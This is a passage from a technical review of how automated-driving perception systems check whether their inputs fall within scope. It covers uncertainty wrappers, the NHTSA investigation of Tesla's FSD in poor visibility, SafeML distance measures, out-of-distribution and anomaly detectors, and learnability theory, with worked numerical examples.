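They also use a decision tree to refine the limits from simulated drives, and their published example shows why people need to check the output. One rule places speeds above about 44 km/h outside the ODD. Another rule, with the same conditions on lighting, fog and sun angle, places speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if rain stays below a limit. The two rules contradict each other at 60 km/h on a dry day.

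To demonstrate the method, the researchers changed the weather in the CARLA simulator while a car with a camera and laser scanner drove, and the network calculated confidence scores from weather, road type and speed. This showed that the scores can be calculated during a drive. The researchers did not compare them with the detector's actual errors, so the test does not show whether a score of 90% means that the detector is right 90% of the time.

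### Tesla's cameras in fog, dust and glare

On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into a check of this kind on cars already on the road, Tesla's "degradation detection system". This software is supposed to recognise when poor visibility has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driver assistance, so the driver has to supervise it and take over when it fails. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone.

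NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD began with four crashes, and by the time the agency closed the first phase on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in these crashes FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed other crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

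Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but would probably have made no difference in the other six.

NHTSA has upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last investigative step in its process according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The new phase covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), up from about 2.4 million. The latest published step seems to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July 2026 that gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. The agency has not yet decided whether there is a defect.

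In several of the letter's 24 requests, NHTSA effectively asks for a scope statement and a test of the scope check. It asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which visibility conditions make the system disengage, and which ones it cannot recognise. For two versions of the "Vision Failsafe" software, it asks for the size of the training and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare and airborne dust, and the counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. These are questions about a learned classifier, so the regress applies here as well. NHTSA also describes the driving software as relying exclusively on cameras, so if the failsafe uses the same cameras, it has no independent sensor to fall back on.

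NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. At 100 km/h, a car covers 60 m in just over two seconds, so if fog has cut visibility to 60 m, a detector that needs two seconds to decide gives the driver no useful warning of a stationary car. UN Regulation No. 157 allows a driver ten seconds to respond, and a car at that speed covers 278 m in that time. A scope check therefore has to detect fog before the vehicle is deep in it.

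The agency is also asking how changes that Tesla made after April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking affected the rate of misses. Any such check involves a trade-off between false alarms and misses. A detector that examines the view once a second for eight hours makes 28,800 decisions, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 29 false alarms a day. Engineers will be tempted to raise the threshold to reduce them, but each increase makes the detector miss more real fog.

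The nine crashes show that a check for degraded cameras can miss ordinary conditions such as glare, which engineers could easily have listed. They don't show how often the check fails, because NHTSA selected only crashes and doesn't say how many drives through fog ended with a timely warning. The count may also be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

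### Conditions that nobody listed

A limit check can only find violations of limits that somebody wrote down. The new sign on the robotaxi's route breaks none of them, so the check returns a *p* close to zero. The check would also miss a speed limit on a new kind of electronic display that flickers in the camera, or a film crew's prop signs left standing overnight. Engineers could add a limit for each case, but usually only after the fleet had encountered it.

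The reported *p* is therefore the probability that the input breaks one of the listed limits. Suppose that listed violations occur in 0.1% of inputs and unlisted ones in another 0.3%. With *u* at 0.2%, the wrapper reports an average bound of about 0.3%, but a bound that included every out-of-scope input would be about 0.6%. The engineers cannot calculate the second figure from their sensors, because the unlisted violations don't change any of the readings.

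NHTSA's request that Tesla identify the conditions its system cannot recognise raises the same difficulty. Tesla can list the conditions in which it has seen the system fail, and a good hazard analysis will add some that it anticipates but has not seen. To catch the rest, a vehicle needs a check that works without a list, such as one that compares the camera image itself with the development data.

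## Checking scope by comparing inputs with the development data

Engineers can also check scope without a list, by comparing each camera image with the images they used to develop and test the recogniser. If the image differs too much from those, the vehicle raises an alarm. Engineers don't have to foresee the new sign or the flickering display, but they do have to decide what counts as different and how to measure it.

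An out-of-distribution input is one that is improbable under the distribution of the development data. Dario and colleagues distinguish two causes. In a covariate shift, the scene looks different but contains the same kinds of things, as in fog or with a new camera. In a semantic shift, the scene contains something new, such as a sign type missing from the development data. Semantic shifts are harder to detect because the monitor has to interpret the image.

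Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* that engineers use input shifts as a proxy for a model's performance because the correct answers are often unavailable at runtime. This proxy fails if the authorities change what an existing sign means, because the sign still looks the same.

"Improbable" also differs from "out of scope". Let *f*_in(*x*) be the probability density of image *x* among in-scope images, *f*_out(*x*) its density among all others, and π the share of images that are out of scope. By Bayes' theorem, the out-of-scope probability that the uncertainty wrapper needs is

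*p* = π *f*_out(*x*) / (π *f*_out(*x*) + (1 − π) *f*_in(*x*)).

The development data contain information only about *f*_in, the density of in-scope images. A snow-covered stop sign may have a low *f*_in because snow is rare, even if the engineers tested the recogniser on a thousand such signs. To convert a low density into a probability that an image is out of scope, they must assume something about what out-of-scope images look like.

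The development data can also represent the scope poorly. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images of runways against their operational design domain and found that only 7,868, about 64%, were inside it. They removed the rest. A monitor trained on the full set would have accepted landing approaches outside the domain because they resembled its training data.

### One image or a batch

A single-input detector scores each image separately. Dario and colleagues built a simple one that measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It flags an image if any of these measurements is extreme compared with the training data. If the limits exclude 1% of familiar images on each property, the detector raises a false alarm on up to 4% of them. It may well flag a badly overexposed image, but it would probably miss a new sign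 in ordinary daylight, because the image's brightness and edges would be ordinary.

The alternative is to collect a batch of recent images and compare their distribution with that of the development data. This can reveal changes that are too small to notice in any one image. Suppose a plastic lens cover slowly clouds over and contrast falls by a tenth. Each image is still within the normal range, but fifty low-contrast images in a row are suspicious. However, the comparison can miss a single strange image, because one image in fifty hardly changes the distribution.

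### SafeML

SafeML is a method of the second kind. Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites it, according to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025). Like the uncertainty wrapper, SafeML leaves the model unchanged. *Keep your Distance* (2022), a study by Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues at Mannheim, Fraunhofer IESE and Hull, describes how it works.

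Before release, engineers choose features, which are numbers that describe an input. For each feature and each class, they store the empirical distribution function *F*(*x*), the share of training inputs whose value is at most *x*. In operation, the software fills a buffer with recent inputs, computes the same functions for them, and measures the statistical distance between the two sets of functions. If the distance is below a threshold, the system accepts the model's output. If it is slightly above, the system can collect more data, and if it is far above, the system can call an operator.

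The simplest such measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two distribution functions:

*D* = maximum over *x* of |*F*_recent(*x*) − *F*_dev(*x*)|.

Suppose ten development images have contrast values of 20, 30, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five recent images have values of 25, 35, 42, 44 and 58. At a contrast of 44, *F*_dev is 3/10 and *F*_recent is 4/5. This is the largest gap between the two, so *D* = 0.5.

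That distance proves little with so few images. When two samples come from the same distribution, the distance exceeds roughly 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*) in 5% of comparisons, where *n* and *m* are the sample sizes. This threshold is 0.74 for samples of five and ten images. With a very large development set, it is 0.19 for 50 recent images and 0.12 for 120, so the method needs a buffer of recent images.

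SafeML can use other distances. The Cramér–von Mises distance adds up the squared gaps over the whole range, and the Anderson–Darling distance does the same with more weight on extreme values. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every image lost 5 points of contrast, the Wasserstein distance would be 5.

The original method did not specify how large the buffer and the threshold should be. Farhad and colleagues studied both in the CARLA simulator, with a model that classified a car's driving style as safe, moderate or dangerous. A power analysis, which estimates how many samples a test needs to detect a given difference, gave 91. They added a margin and used 120 frames, which took four seconds to collect. For their nearest-neighbour model, the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the training data was 0.019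 for correctly classified inputs and 0.083 for misclassified ones. They based the initial threshold on the distances of misclassified inputs, then raised it in small steps until false alarms were acceptably rare.

Their evaluation was lenient because it left out the difficult batches, counting only those the model got at least 80% right (good) or entirely wrong (bad). Even so, the trade-off between correct and false alarms was much worse for dangerous driving than for moderate driving.

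The same study came close to testing a new sign. A network trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark was 99.73% accurate, which left too few errors to study. The researchers therefore excluded one sign type and treated it as out of scope, which lowered accuracy to 97.5%. With enough images, the distances for the misread group no longer overlapped with those for the correctly read group. But the misread group consisted mostly of the excluded sign, whereas a car would encounter such a sign among familiar ones.

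Thresholds have remained a weak point. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts the method to quantum machine learning, still lists their tuning as a challenge.

### From a distance to an expected error

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, replaced the verdict of "trust" or "don't trust" with a number between 0 and 1, partly because the uncertainty wrapper needs a continuous value for scope compliance. They calibrated the estimate on traffic signs.

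1. They trained a 12-layer network on the original images of the German benchmark. It reached 99.6% accuracy on clean validation images.
2. They took half of the test images and added artificial fog to three quarters of them and frost to three quarters, so that half of these images got both.
3. They ran the network on the images and separated the ones it read correctly from the ones it misread.
4. They built batches with different proportions of the two groups, from all wrong to all right, and shuffled each batch.
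5. They measured each batch's distance from the training data.
6. They fitted a curve that predicts a batch's error rate from its distance.

Each batch held 50 images. To choose this size, the researchers repeatedly drew random groups of correctly read images and random groups of misread images, and found how large the groups had to be for the statistical tests to accept every correctly read group and reject every misread one. For the earlier driving-style data, the same procedure gave a size of 140 samples, slightly more than the 120 used before.

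The features came from the network's last layer, which outputs 100 numbers per image. Principal component analysis, which combines many related numbers into a few new ones, reduced the 100 numbers to 11 components that kept at least 85% of the variation. The researchers computed a distance for each component and averaged the distances. Distances based on raw pixels separated the groups less clearly.

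For most of the distances, the fitted curve is a polynomial of degree two:

estimate(*d*) = *a d*² + *b d* + *c*.

The estimate is 0 below the smallest distance in the calibration set and 1 above the largest. (The printed formula has one inequality reversed and would also return 0 for distances in between.) With invented values of *a* = 4, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = −0.05, a batch at a distance of 0.3 gets an estimate of 0.36 + 0.24 − 0.05 = 0.55, or 55%. A vehicle that rejects batches with estimates above 50% would reject this one.

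The researchers added the Epps–Singleton test, which compares the Fourier transforms of the two distributions instead of their distribution functions. The test needed a logarithmic curve.

### The test on German signs

For the test, Farhad and colleagues corrupted a separate set of images in three ways: with fog and frost again, with frost and snow, and with motion blur and defocus blur. They rejected every batch with an estimate above 50%. They counted a rejection as false if the network had misread less than half the batch, and an accepted batch as missed if the network had misread more than half. The cells show batches rejected, falsely rejected and missed.

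| Distance | Fog and frost (familiar) | Frost and snow (half familiar) | Two kinds of blur (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 11 / 0 / 1 | 14 / 7 / 3 | 13 / 5 / 0 |
| Cramér–von Mises | 9 / 3 / 2 | 12 / 6 / 2 | 15 / 7 / 0 |
| Anderson–Darling | 10 / 4 / 2 | 16 / 10 / 2 | 15 / 7 / 0 |
| Wasserstein | 14 / 7 / 2 | 20 / 13 / 1 | 16 / 8 / 0 |
| Epps–Singleton | 11 / 4 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 4 | 16 / 9 / 0 |

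The last column is encouraging because the estimate, though made without any blurred images, caught every bad batch with these five distances. However, false rejections were common, making up between a third and two thirds of all rejections in every cell but one.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov result for fog and frost looks doubtful. The number of bad batches equals rejections minus false rejections plus misses, and it can't depend on which distance is used. In the first column, this result implies 12 bad batches, while the others imply 8 or 9. If there were 8, and the method rejected 11 batches and missed 1 bad one, then 4 of its rejections were false.

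The researchers also compared the estimate with the older SafeML thresholds on fog and frost, using a stricter limit of 40% error. Many more batches are bad at this limit because the network misread about 36% of the corrupted test images, which puts a typical batch just below it.

| Method, with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Rejected | Falsely rejected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New estimate | 139 | 16 | 15 |
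| SafeML, earlier thresholds | 89 | 72 | 97 |
| SafeML, retuned thresholds | 0 | 0 | 104 |

These rows also cover different sets of bad batches, since their implied totals are 138, 114 and 104. That makes the comparison rough, but a mismatch of this size can't explain why the new estimate caught most bad batches and the retuned thresholds caught none.

The fitted curve always rises with distance, so rejecting every batch with an estimate above 40% is the same as rejecting every batch beyond a certain distance. With the same features and distance measure, a SafeML threshold at that distance would make identical decisions. The new method's advantage in this table therefore probably comes from a better way of finding the threshold. The curve also provides an estimate that other software can use.

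Fraunhofer IESE later published a demonstration of the estimate with AlexNet, an older image classifier, using 1,500 calibration batches. Ten batches of traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, and ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1. A second demonstration used a person detector trained on everyday photographs. Similar photographs scored at most 0.15, and street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset scored 0.43 to 0.47. With a limit of 0.5, the vehicle would have accepted all of those street scenes.

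### What the estimate measures

The wrapper needs the out-of-scope probability *p*. The paper describes its calibration batches as mixtures of images inside and outside the operational design domain, but the algorithm sorts the images by whether the network's output was correct. A foggy image with a correct output goes into the "compliant" group, and a clear image with an incorrect output goes into the non-compliant group. The curve therefore estimates the error rate of a batch rather than *p*.

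If engineers use this number as *p* in the wrapper's formula, they count some errors twice. Suppose fog is in scope, the recogniser misreads 20% of signs in fog, and the wrapper's decision tree correctly assigns a bound of 20%. If the batch estimate is also 20%, the formula gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% instead of 20%. The wrapper classifies fog and frost on the lens as input quality, at least when the engineers have included them in the scope, so the test with corrupted images provides little information about scope compliance.

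*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge monitors by how well they discard wrong outputs. It shows that ranking monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs can fail to identify the one that is best at catching errors. The argument seems partly right, but the wrapper has a separate layer for scope because nobody knows the error rate outside the scope, and a curve fitted to fog and frost doesn't supply that rate. For example, a new sign might lie close to the training data and still be misread every time.

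The choice of features makes this more likely. The last layer of a recogniser contains what the network uses to tell known signs apart, and training tends to remove everything else. If the network classifies a new sign as "speed limit 30", the 100 numbers may look much like those of a real one. Principal component analysis then keeps the directions in which familiar signs vary most, and a new sign might differ only in the directions that are dropped. Dario and colleagues would not call this an out-of-distribution monitor, because an alarm based on the network's internal values can mean either that the input is strange or that the network has misinterpreted an ordinary one.

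Averaging over components can also hide a large shift in one of them. If one component shifts by 0.5 and the other ten stay at 0.05, the average is only 0.09. A distance computed one feature at a time ignores how the features combine. Suppose half the signs in the development data are red and round, and the other half are blue and square. A batch split equally between square red signs and round blue ones has the same share of each colour and each shape, so both distances are zero. Farhad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest distances that compare all features together, which take more computation.

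The out-of-scope estimate is also much less precise than the wrapper's in-scope bound. In the Fraunhofer demonstration, two of the ten batches of ordinary traffic signs scored 0.09 and 0.11. With an in-scope bound of 0.2%, an estimate of 0.11 raises the overall bound to about 11%, even though the images belong to the benchmark. An estimate of zero is no safer, because even if someone checked 50 independent images and found all of them in scope, the upper bound on the out-of-scope share would be 12.9% at 99.9% confidence.

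### Fifty images, two signs

Checking images in batches delays the result. At 30 frames per second, a car takes 1.7 seconds to collect 50 images, and at 50 km/h it travels 23 metres in that time. The result also applies to the whole batch, so it doesn't show which image was unusual.

Since a car takes dozens of images as it approaches a sign, 50 consecutive images may show only two signs. They will differ from the benchmark's mix of 43 sign types, so the distance may be large even if both signs are ordinary. Comparing each sign type only with training images of the same type, as the original SafeML procedure does, reduces this problem, but 25 images of one physical sign still share the same dirt, background and lighting.

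If the vehicle keeps one image per sign instead, a robotaxi that passes 400 signs a day takes an eighth of a day to fill the 50-image buffer. A single new sign then has almost no effect, because replacing one of the 50 images can change a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance by at most 0.02, and chance alone often produces distances several times larger.

Batch comparison seems better suited to the operator's office than to the car. At one image per sign, a hundred robotaxis would supply 40,000 images a day. If the development set is very large, this lowers the distance that chance alone would exceed 5% of the time to about 0.007. New signs that make up 1% of the images can shift the distance by up to 0.01, so they might be just detectable. Detection would be harder in practice because the fleet keeps passing the same signs, so the images are not independent. A camera that slowly loses contrast, or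 new street lamps in a district, would affect far more of the images and be detectable much sooner.

### Detectors for single images

To react to one strange sign, the vehicle needs a score for each individual image. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that give such scores on whole street scenes. They used large networks that other researchers had trained on broad collections of images. Each network turned a scene into a list of 512 to 1,536 numbers. They then fitted a probability density to the lists for Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes mostly from German cities. A new scene counts as unfamiliar if its list has a low density under this fit.

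Their best combination paired an image network from the object detector Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is a learned, reversible transformation that turns a complicated distribution into a bell curve, which lets software calculate the original distribution's density. The researchers set each method's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar scenes, then measured what share of unfamiliar scenes it accepted, compared with the 95% that random guessing would accept.

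| Unfamiliar scenes | Best new detector | GradNorm | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real lost cargo on the road | 16% | 43% | 97% |
| Objects inserted by software | 2% | 94% | 97% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 6% | 99% |
| Artificial rain | 2% | 0% | 99% |

The energy score, an older method, did no better than guessing here, although it looks promising in theory. It uses the logarithm of the sum of exp(*z_j*), where the *z_j* are the classifier's raw values for each known type. The logarithm is about 6 for raw values of 6, 2 and 1 and about −4 for raw values of −4, −8 and −9, whereas the softmax scores are the same in both cases. GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, did well on weather but badly on inserted objects.

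The new detector also performed worse in some conditions. It accepted 36% of scenes with light artificial fog and 35% of real rainy scenes, but only 2% to 8% of real scenes in fog, in snow or at night. Keser and colleagues note that the artificial rain, unlike the real rain, included drops on the lens, which may explain the difference.

A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar scenes rejects the other 5%. At one check per second, that would be 1,440 false alarms in an eight-hour day. Suppose 1% of scenes contain something like the lost cargo. When the detector accepts a scene, the probability that it is unfamiliar is

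*p* = (0.01 × 0.16) / (0.01 × 0.16 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17%,

which a safety argument could perhaps tolerate. When it raises an alarm, the probability is still only about 15%. Both figures hold only if the unfamiliar scenes on the road resemble those in the test.

Perception does not always fail in scenes that the detector rates as unfamiliar. The detector separated photographs of Indian roads from the German ones almost perfectly. Keser and colleagues then used a network trained on Cityscapes to label each pixel of the Indian photographs as road, car, person and so on. The average overlap between its labels and the correct ones was 44%, and it rose to 49% when they kept only the quarter of the photographs that the detector rated as most familiar. The score is related to error, but a vehicle that discarded three quarters of its images for that improvement would have few left to use for driving.

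### Detectors that mark the strange object

Other detectors score each part of an image to locate any unfamiliar object. The usual benchmark is Segment Me If You Can, which has one track for small obstacles on the road and one for larger anomalies anywhere in the scene. Its main measure is average precision, the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over different thresholds. It also reports the false alarm rate, the share of normal pixels that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones.

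*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) and *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) seem to report the strongest recent results. They also list two slightly older competing methods, UNO (2024) and UEM (2025).

| Detector | Obstacles: precision | Obstacles: false alarms | Anomalies: precision | Anomalies: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe (September 2026) | 95.5% | 0.04% | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| LARAD (July 2026) | 90.6% | 0.07% | 96.6% | 2.5% |
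| UEM (2025) | 94.4% | 0.1% | 95.6% | 4.7% |
| UNO (2024) | 93.2% | 0.2% | 96.3% | 2.0% |

SAFe fits a separate density for each known class, such as road or car, and adds them up, weighted by how common each class is. A second model then divides the image into objects, and SAFe averages the anomaly score over each one. It also sets the score to the minimum wherever the second model recognises road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky, which removes false alarms from things such as drawings on the asphalt. On photographs of small lost objects, these two steps raised average precision from 60% to 81%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 2.5% to 11%.

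SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card. A car at 50 km/h covers 107 metres in that time, so SAFe can't yet warn a moving vehicle. LARAD uses a single network to avoid this sort of delay. A detector that looks only for strange textures may miss a familiar object that is dangerous because of where it is, such as a traffic cone in the middle of the lane. Mu and colleagues therefore also trained LARAD on over 6,000 images they made by moving objects from Cityscapes scenes onto the road. LARAD does less well on very small obstacles, where it had 11.6% false alarms.

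Some detectors get close to these results without retraining. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 92.8% on the anomaly track, with 2.9% false alarms.

These high scores depend heavily on the benchmark. On ISSU, a larger and newer one, SAFe's average precision for anomalies was 29% to 32% when Delić and colleagues trained it on Cityscapes, and 54% to 59% when they trained it on ISSU's own images. Average precision also falls when anomalous pixels are rarer, which may explain part of the drop. For obstacles on the road, the version trained on Cityscapes still reached 86% to 94%.

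Nearly all these detectors are designed to find things that don't belong on a road. "Traffic sign" is one of the 19 classes in Cityscapes, so a detector that works correctly should treat the pixels of a new type of sign as normal. The recogniser therefore needs its own detector, which takes the cropped image of the sign and checks it against the types the test covered.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a system of this kind, built for the limited hardware in a vehicle. Its classifier distinguishes 41 sign types and can also output "unknown". It classified a large direction board as "unknown" with 91% confidence when the board's format was missing from its training data. One example can't establish how often the classifier would do this, and many new signs would look more like a speed limit sign than a direction board does, so they may be harder to identify as unknown.

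### After the alarm

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes an anomaly monitor that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Because the network is trained only on familiar scenes, it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, and a large error triggers an alarm. The vehicle then switches from learned perception to a simpler path without AI. Engineers can later use the unfamiliar scenes to improve the learned components.

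Such a path is easier to build for obstacles than for signs, because a laser scanner can detect an obstacle without knowing what it is. For a speed limit, the obvious substitute is the limit stored in the map, but the sign may have been put up after the map was made.

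## Testing whether a scope check works

Before an operator relies on a scope check, someone has to measure its detection rate, which is the share of out-of-scope inputs that it flags. The check also has a false alarm rate, the share of in-scope inputs that it flags, which engineers can measure with the kind of data they already have. For example, if a detector flags 100 of 10,000 independent in-scope signs, its false alarm rate is below 1.4% at 99.9% confidence.

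Measuring a scope check's detection rate would require a representative sample of out-of-scope inputs, which nobody has, as Kläs and colleagues pointed out in 2020 and again in 2022. They describe the task as one-class classification, because all the available examples come from one of the two classes that the detector must separate. Engineers can still compare two detectors on the same selected out-of-scope inputs, but this gives no absolute detection rate. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend such detectors as a last line of defence and consider it questionable to rely on them in a quantitative argument. They treat a satellite position check differently, because data and expert opinion can establish how often it would detect that a vehicle has left Germany.

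The overall detection rate is an average over all kinds of outsiders:

*d* = sum over *k* of *w_k* *d_k*,

where *d_k* is the detection rate for kind *k* and *w_k* is that kind's share of all outsiders. Suppose a detector flags 99% of foreign signs, 90% of signs on flickering displays and 20% of new German designs. If those kinds make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the outsiders, it catches 94% of them. If they make up 10%, 10% and 80%, the same detector catches 35%. Engineers can measure *d_k* for the kinds they include in a test, but the test doesn't give them the shares, or anything about a kind that nobody thought of.

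### When in-scope data are enough

Could a detector learn to recognise outsiders without ever having an example of one? Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended a conference paper of 2022 on this question. In the simplest case, let *R*_in be a detector's false alarm rate, *R*_out the share of outsiders it accepts, and α the share of outsiders among all inputs. Its overall error is then

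*R* = (1 − α) *R*_in + α *R*_out.

Detection is learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible for its family of detectors as it trains on more in-scope examples. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of in-scope and out-of-scope distributions that the assumptions allow.

Fang and colleagues prove that if the assumptions allow every pair of in-scope and out-of-scope distributions, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial family of detectors. The difficulty comes from overlap between the two distributions. For example, a photograph may be too blurred to tell whether it shows an old sign or a new one. The best decision then depends on how common new signs are, which cannot be learned from in-scope examples.

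Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable for fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this offers little reassurance. In the basic version of the finite case, the family of classifiers must also contain almost every possible way of dividing inputs into familiar and unfamiliar.

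Fang and colleagues find conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when out-of-scope images differ clearly from in-scope images in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in all conditions.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They accept an algorithm that is certain to finish eventually, even if nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need. Detection is learnable in several more cases under this looser definition, but they also show that a lack of overlap is still not enough, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper.

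| Assumption | Learnable from in-scope examples? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope and out-of-scope inputs never overlap | No | No |
| They are at least a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the in-scope region has a limited size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes only gradually | Yes | Yes, if the in-scope region has a limited size |
| They never overlap, and the in-scope region has no dents or holes | No, with two or more measured values | No |
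| As in the previous row, and the in-scope inputs have a probability density | Yes | No |

In the second row's case, every outsider is at least a fixed distance from every in-scope input. A detector can then accept any input closer than that distance to an in-scope example and reject everything else. It never accepts an outsider, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the in-scope region.

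New traffic signs probably break this assumption. If the authorities introduced a speed limit of 35, a clean image of the new sign could be closer to a clean image of a 30 sign than an image of a muddy 30 sign is. The guaranteed distance would have to be tiny, and the engineers would need examples of nearly every view of every sign. They also can't check the assumption with in-scope data, because it is partly about out-of-scope inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and the usual benchmarks happen to have convenient properties. Engineers making a safety argument would have to show that the signs on the robotaxi's route have those properties too.

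### Substitutes for out-of-scope inputs

Researchers test detectors on inputs that stand in for unknown ones. Corrupted images are the easiest to make, since software can add fog or blur to any photograph at a chosen strength. Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* describes a scope test made this way from the German sign benchmark. Every corrupted image still showed one of the 43 familiar sign types, so the test can show whether a detector flags degraded images, but not whether it flags a new sign in good weather.

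The evidence is weaker than it looks even for bad weather, because the detector that Keser and colleagues tested missed far more scenes with real rain than with artificial rain.

Left-out classes resemble new signs more closely. Engineers remove one type from the training data and test whether the detector flags it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and lorries, then used dogs as outsiders. They scored each photograph by how far the network's internal values lay from those of the training images. The AUROC was 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random outsider as stranger than a random in-scope input, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its internal values for the two largely overlapped.

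Engineers could leave out each of the German benchmark's 43 sign types in turn and check the lowest detection rate as well as the average, because the next new sign may resemble the hardest case. This requires training 43 networks, none of which is the one in the vehicle, and that difference may matter. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training. Detection improved with the network's accuracy at first, then got worse as more advanced training methods raised accuracy further. No detector was the best for every network.

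A third option is to test the detector on a dataset from another domain. Fraunhofer IESE's demonstration, for example, used house numbers as out-of-scope inputs for a traffic sign network. House numbers differ from traffic signs in both content and style, which should make them easier to detect according to the theory. A detector that fails this test is useless, but passing it is weak evidence because the detector may still miss a sign with a new speed limit.

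Tuning a detector on one set of outsiders can make it worse at detecting others. Li and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and three sets of outsiders. For each set, they found the combinations of internal values that best separated it from the familiar images. Using only these combinations improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the combinations chosen for one set made detection of the other two worse. They also trained a linear classifier on both familiar images and outsiders, but it could not separate the harder sets cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible, which seems too strong because a more flexible classifier might have done better. Still, some outsiders may be hard to detect even when examples of them are available for training.

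According to Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, developers often choose the OOD data for tuning a detector ad hoc, and those data may not represent the unfamiliar inputs it will meet in use. Their method tunes the detector using only the network's own training data. It consistently beat the baseline methods for detectors with many adjustable parameters and did about as well for those with few. This removes one source of bias from the tuning, but developers must still decide which OOD inputs to use in the test.

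Engineers know exactly what each simulated scene contains, and they can add a sign that has never existed and vary its distance, the light and the weather. But they can only add things that somebody has thought of, and a detector may react to the artificial look of the images instead of the sign. The difference between synthetic and real images mattered in the aircraft landing study by Dario and colleagues, who trained their runway detector on synthetic images and left real landing footage out of the test because they would have had to adapt the model first.

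Records of a fleet leaving its operational design domain are the most realistic substitute, but a log of exits contains only those that a sensor or a person noticed. To find the others, people have to label a random sample of everything the fleet recorded. If 0.05% of inputs are out of scope, people need to label about 200,000 to find 100 of them. If the detector had flagged 95 of those 100, its detection rate would be at least 84% at 99.9% confidence, assuming the cases are independent. This estimate reflects a real mix of out-of-scope inputs, but only for the months when the fleet made the recordings, so it doesn't cover later changes such as a new road sign.

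### What the wrapper studies tested

Most published tests of the uncertainty wrapper avoid the problem by including no out-of-scope inputs. Groß and colleagues chose all the data for their study of sign sequences from inside the target application scope and built no scope compliance model. Jöckel and colleagues did not build one for their study of blood cells either. They suggest that such a model could check whether a cell's light signals are in the common range or use an out-of-distribution score for those signals, but they tried neither. Gerber and colleagues compared ways of building the decision tree, which concerns only the in-scope part of the wrapper. The batch estimate by Farhad and colleagues does target scope, but they calibrated and tested it against whether the network's outputs were correct.

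Kläs and Jöckel varied the scope check in a pedestrian detection example and reported, in half a line of their poster, that scope compliance checks reduce variance. Variance, a part of the Brier score, depends only on the model's error rate, but a scope check can lower it by removing outputs from the set being scored.

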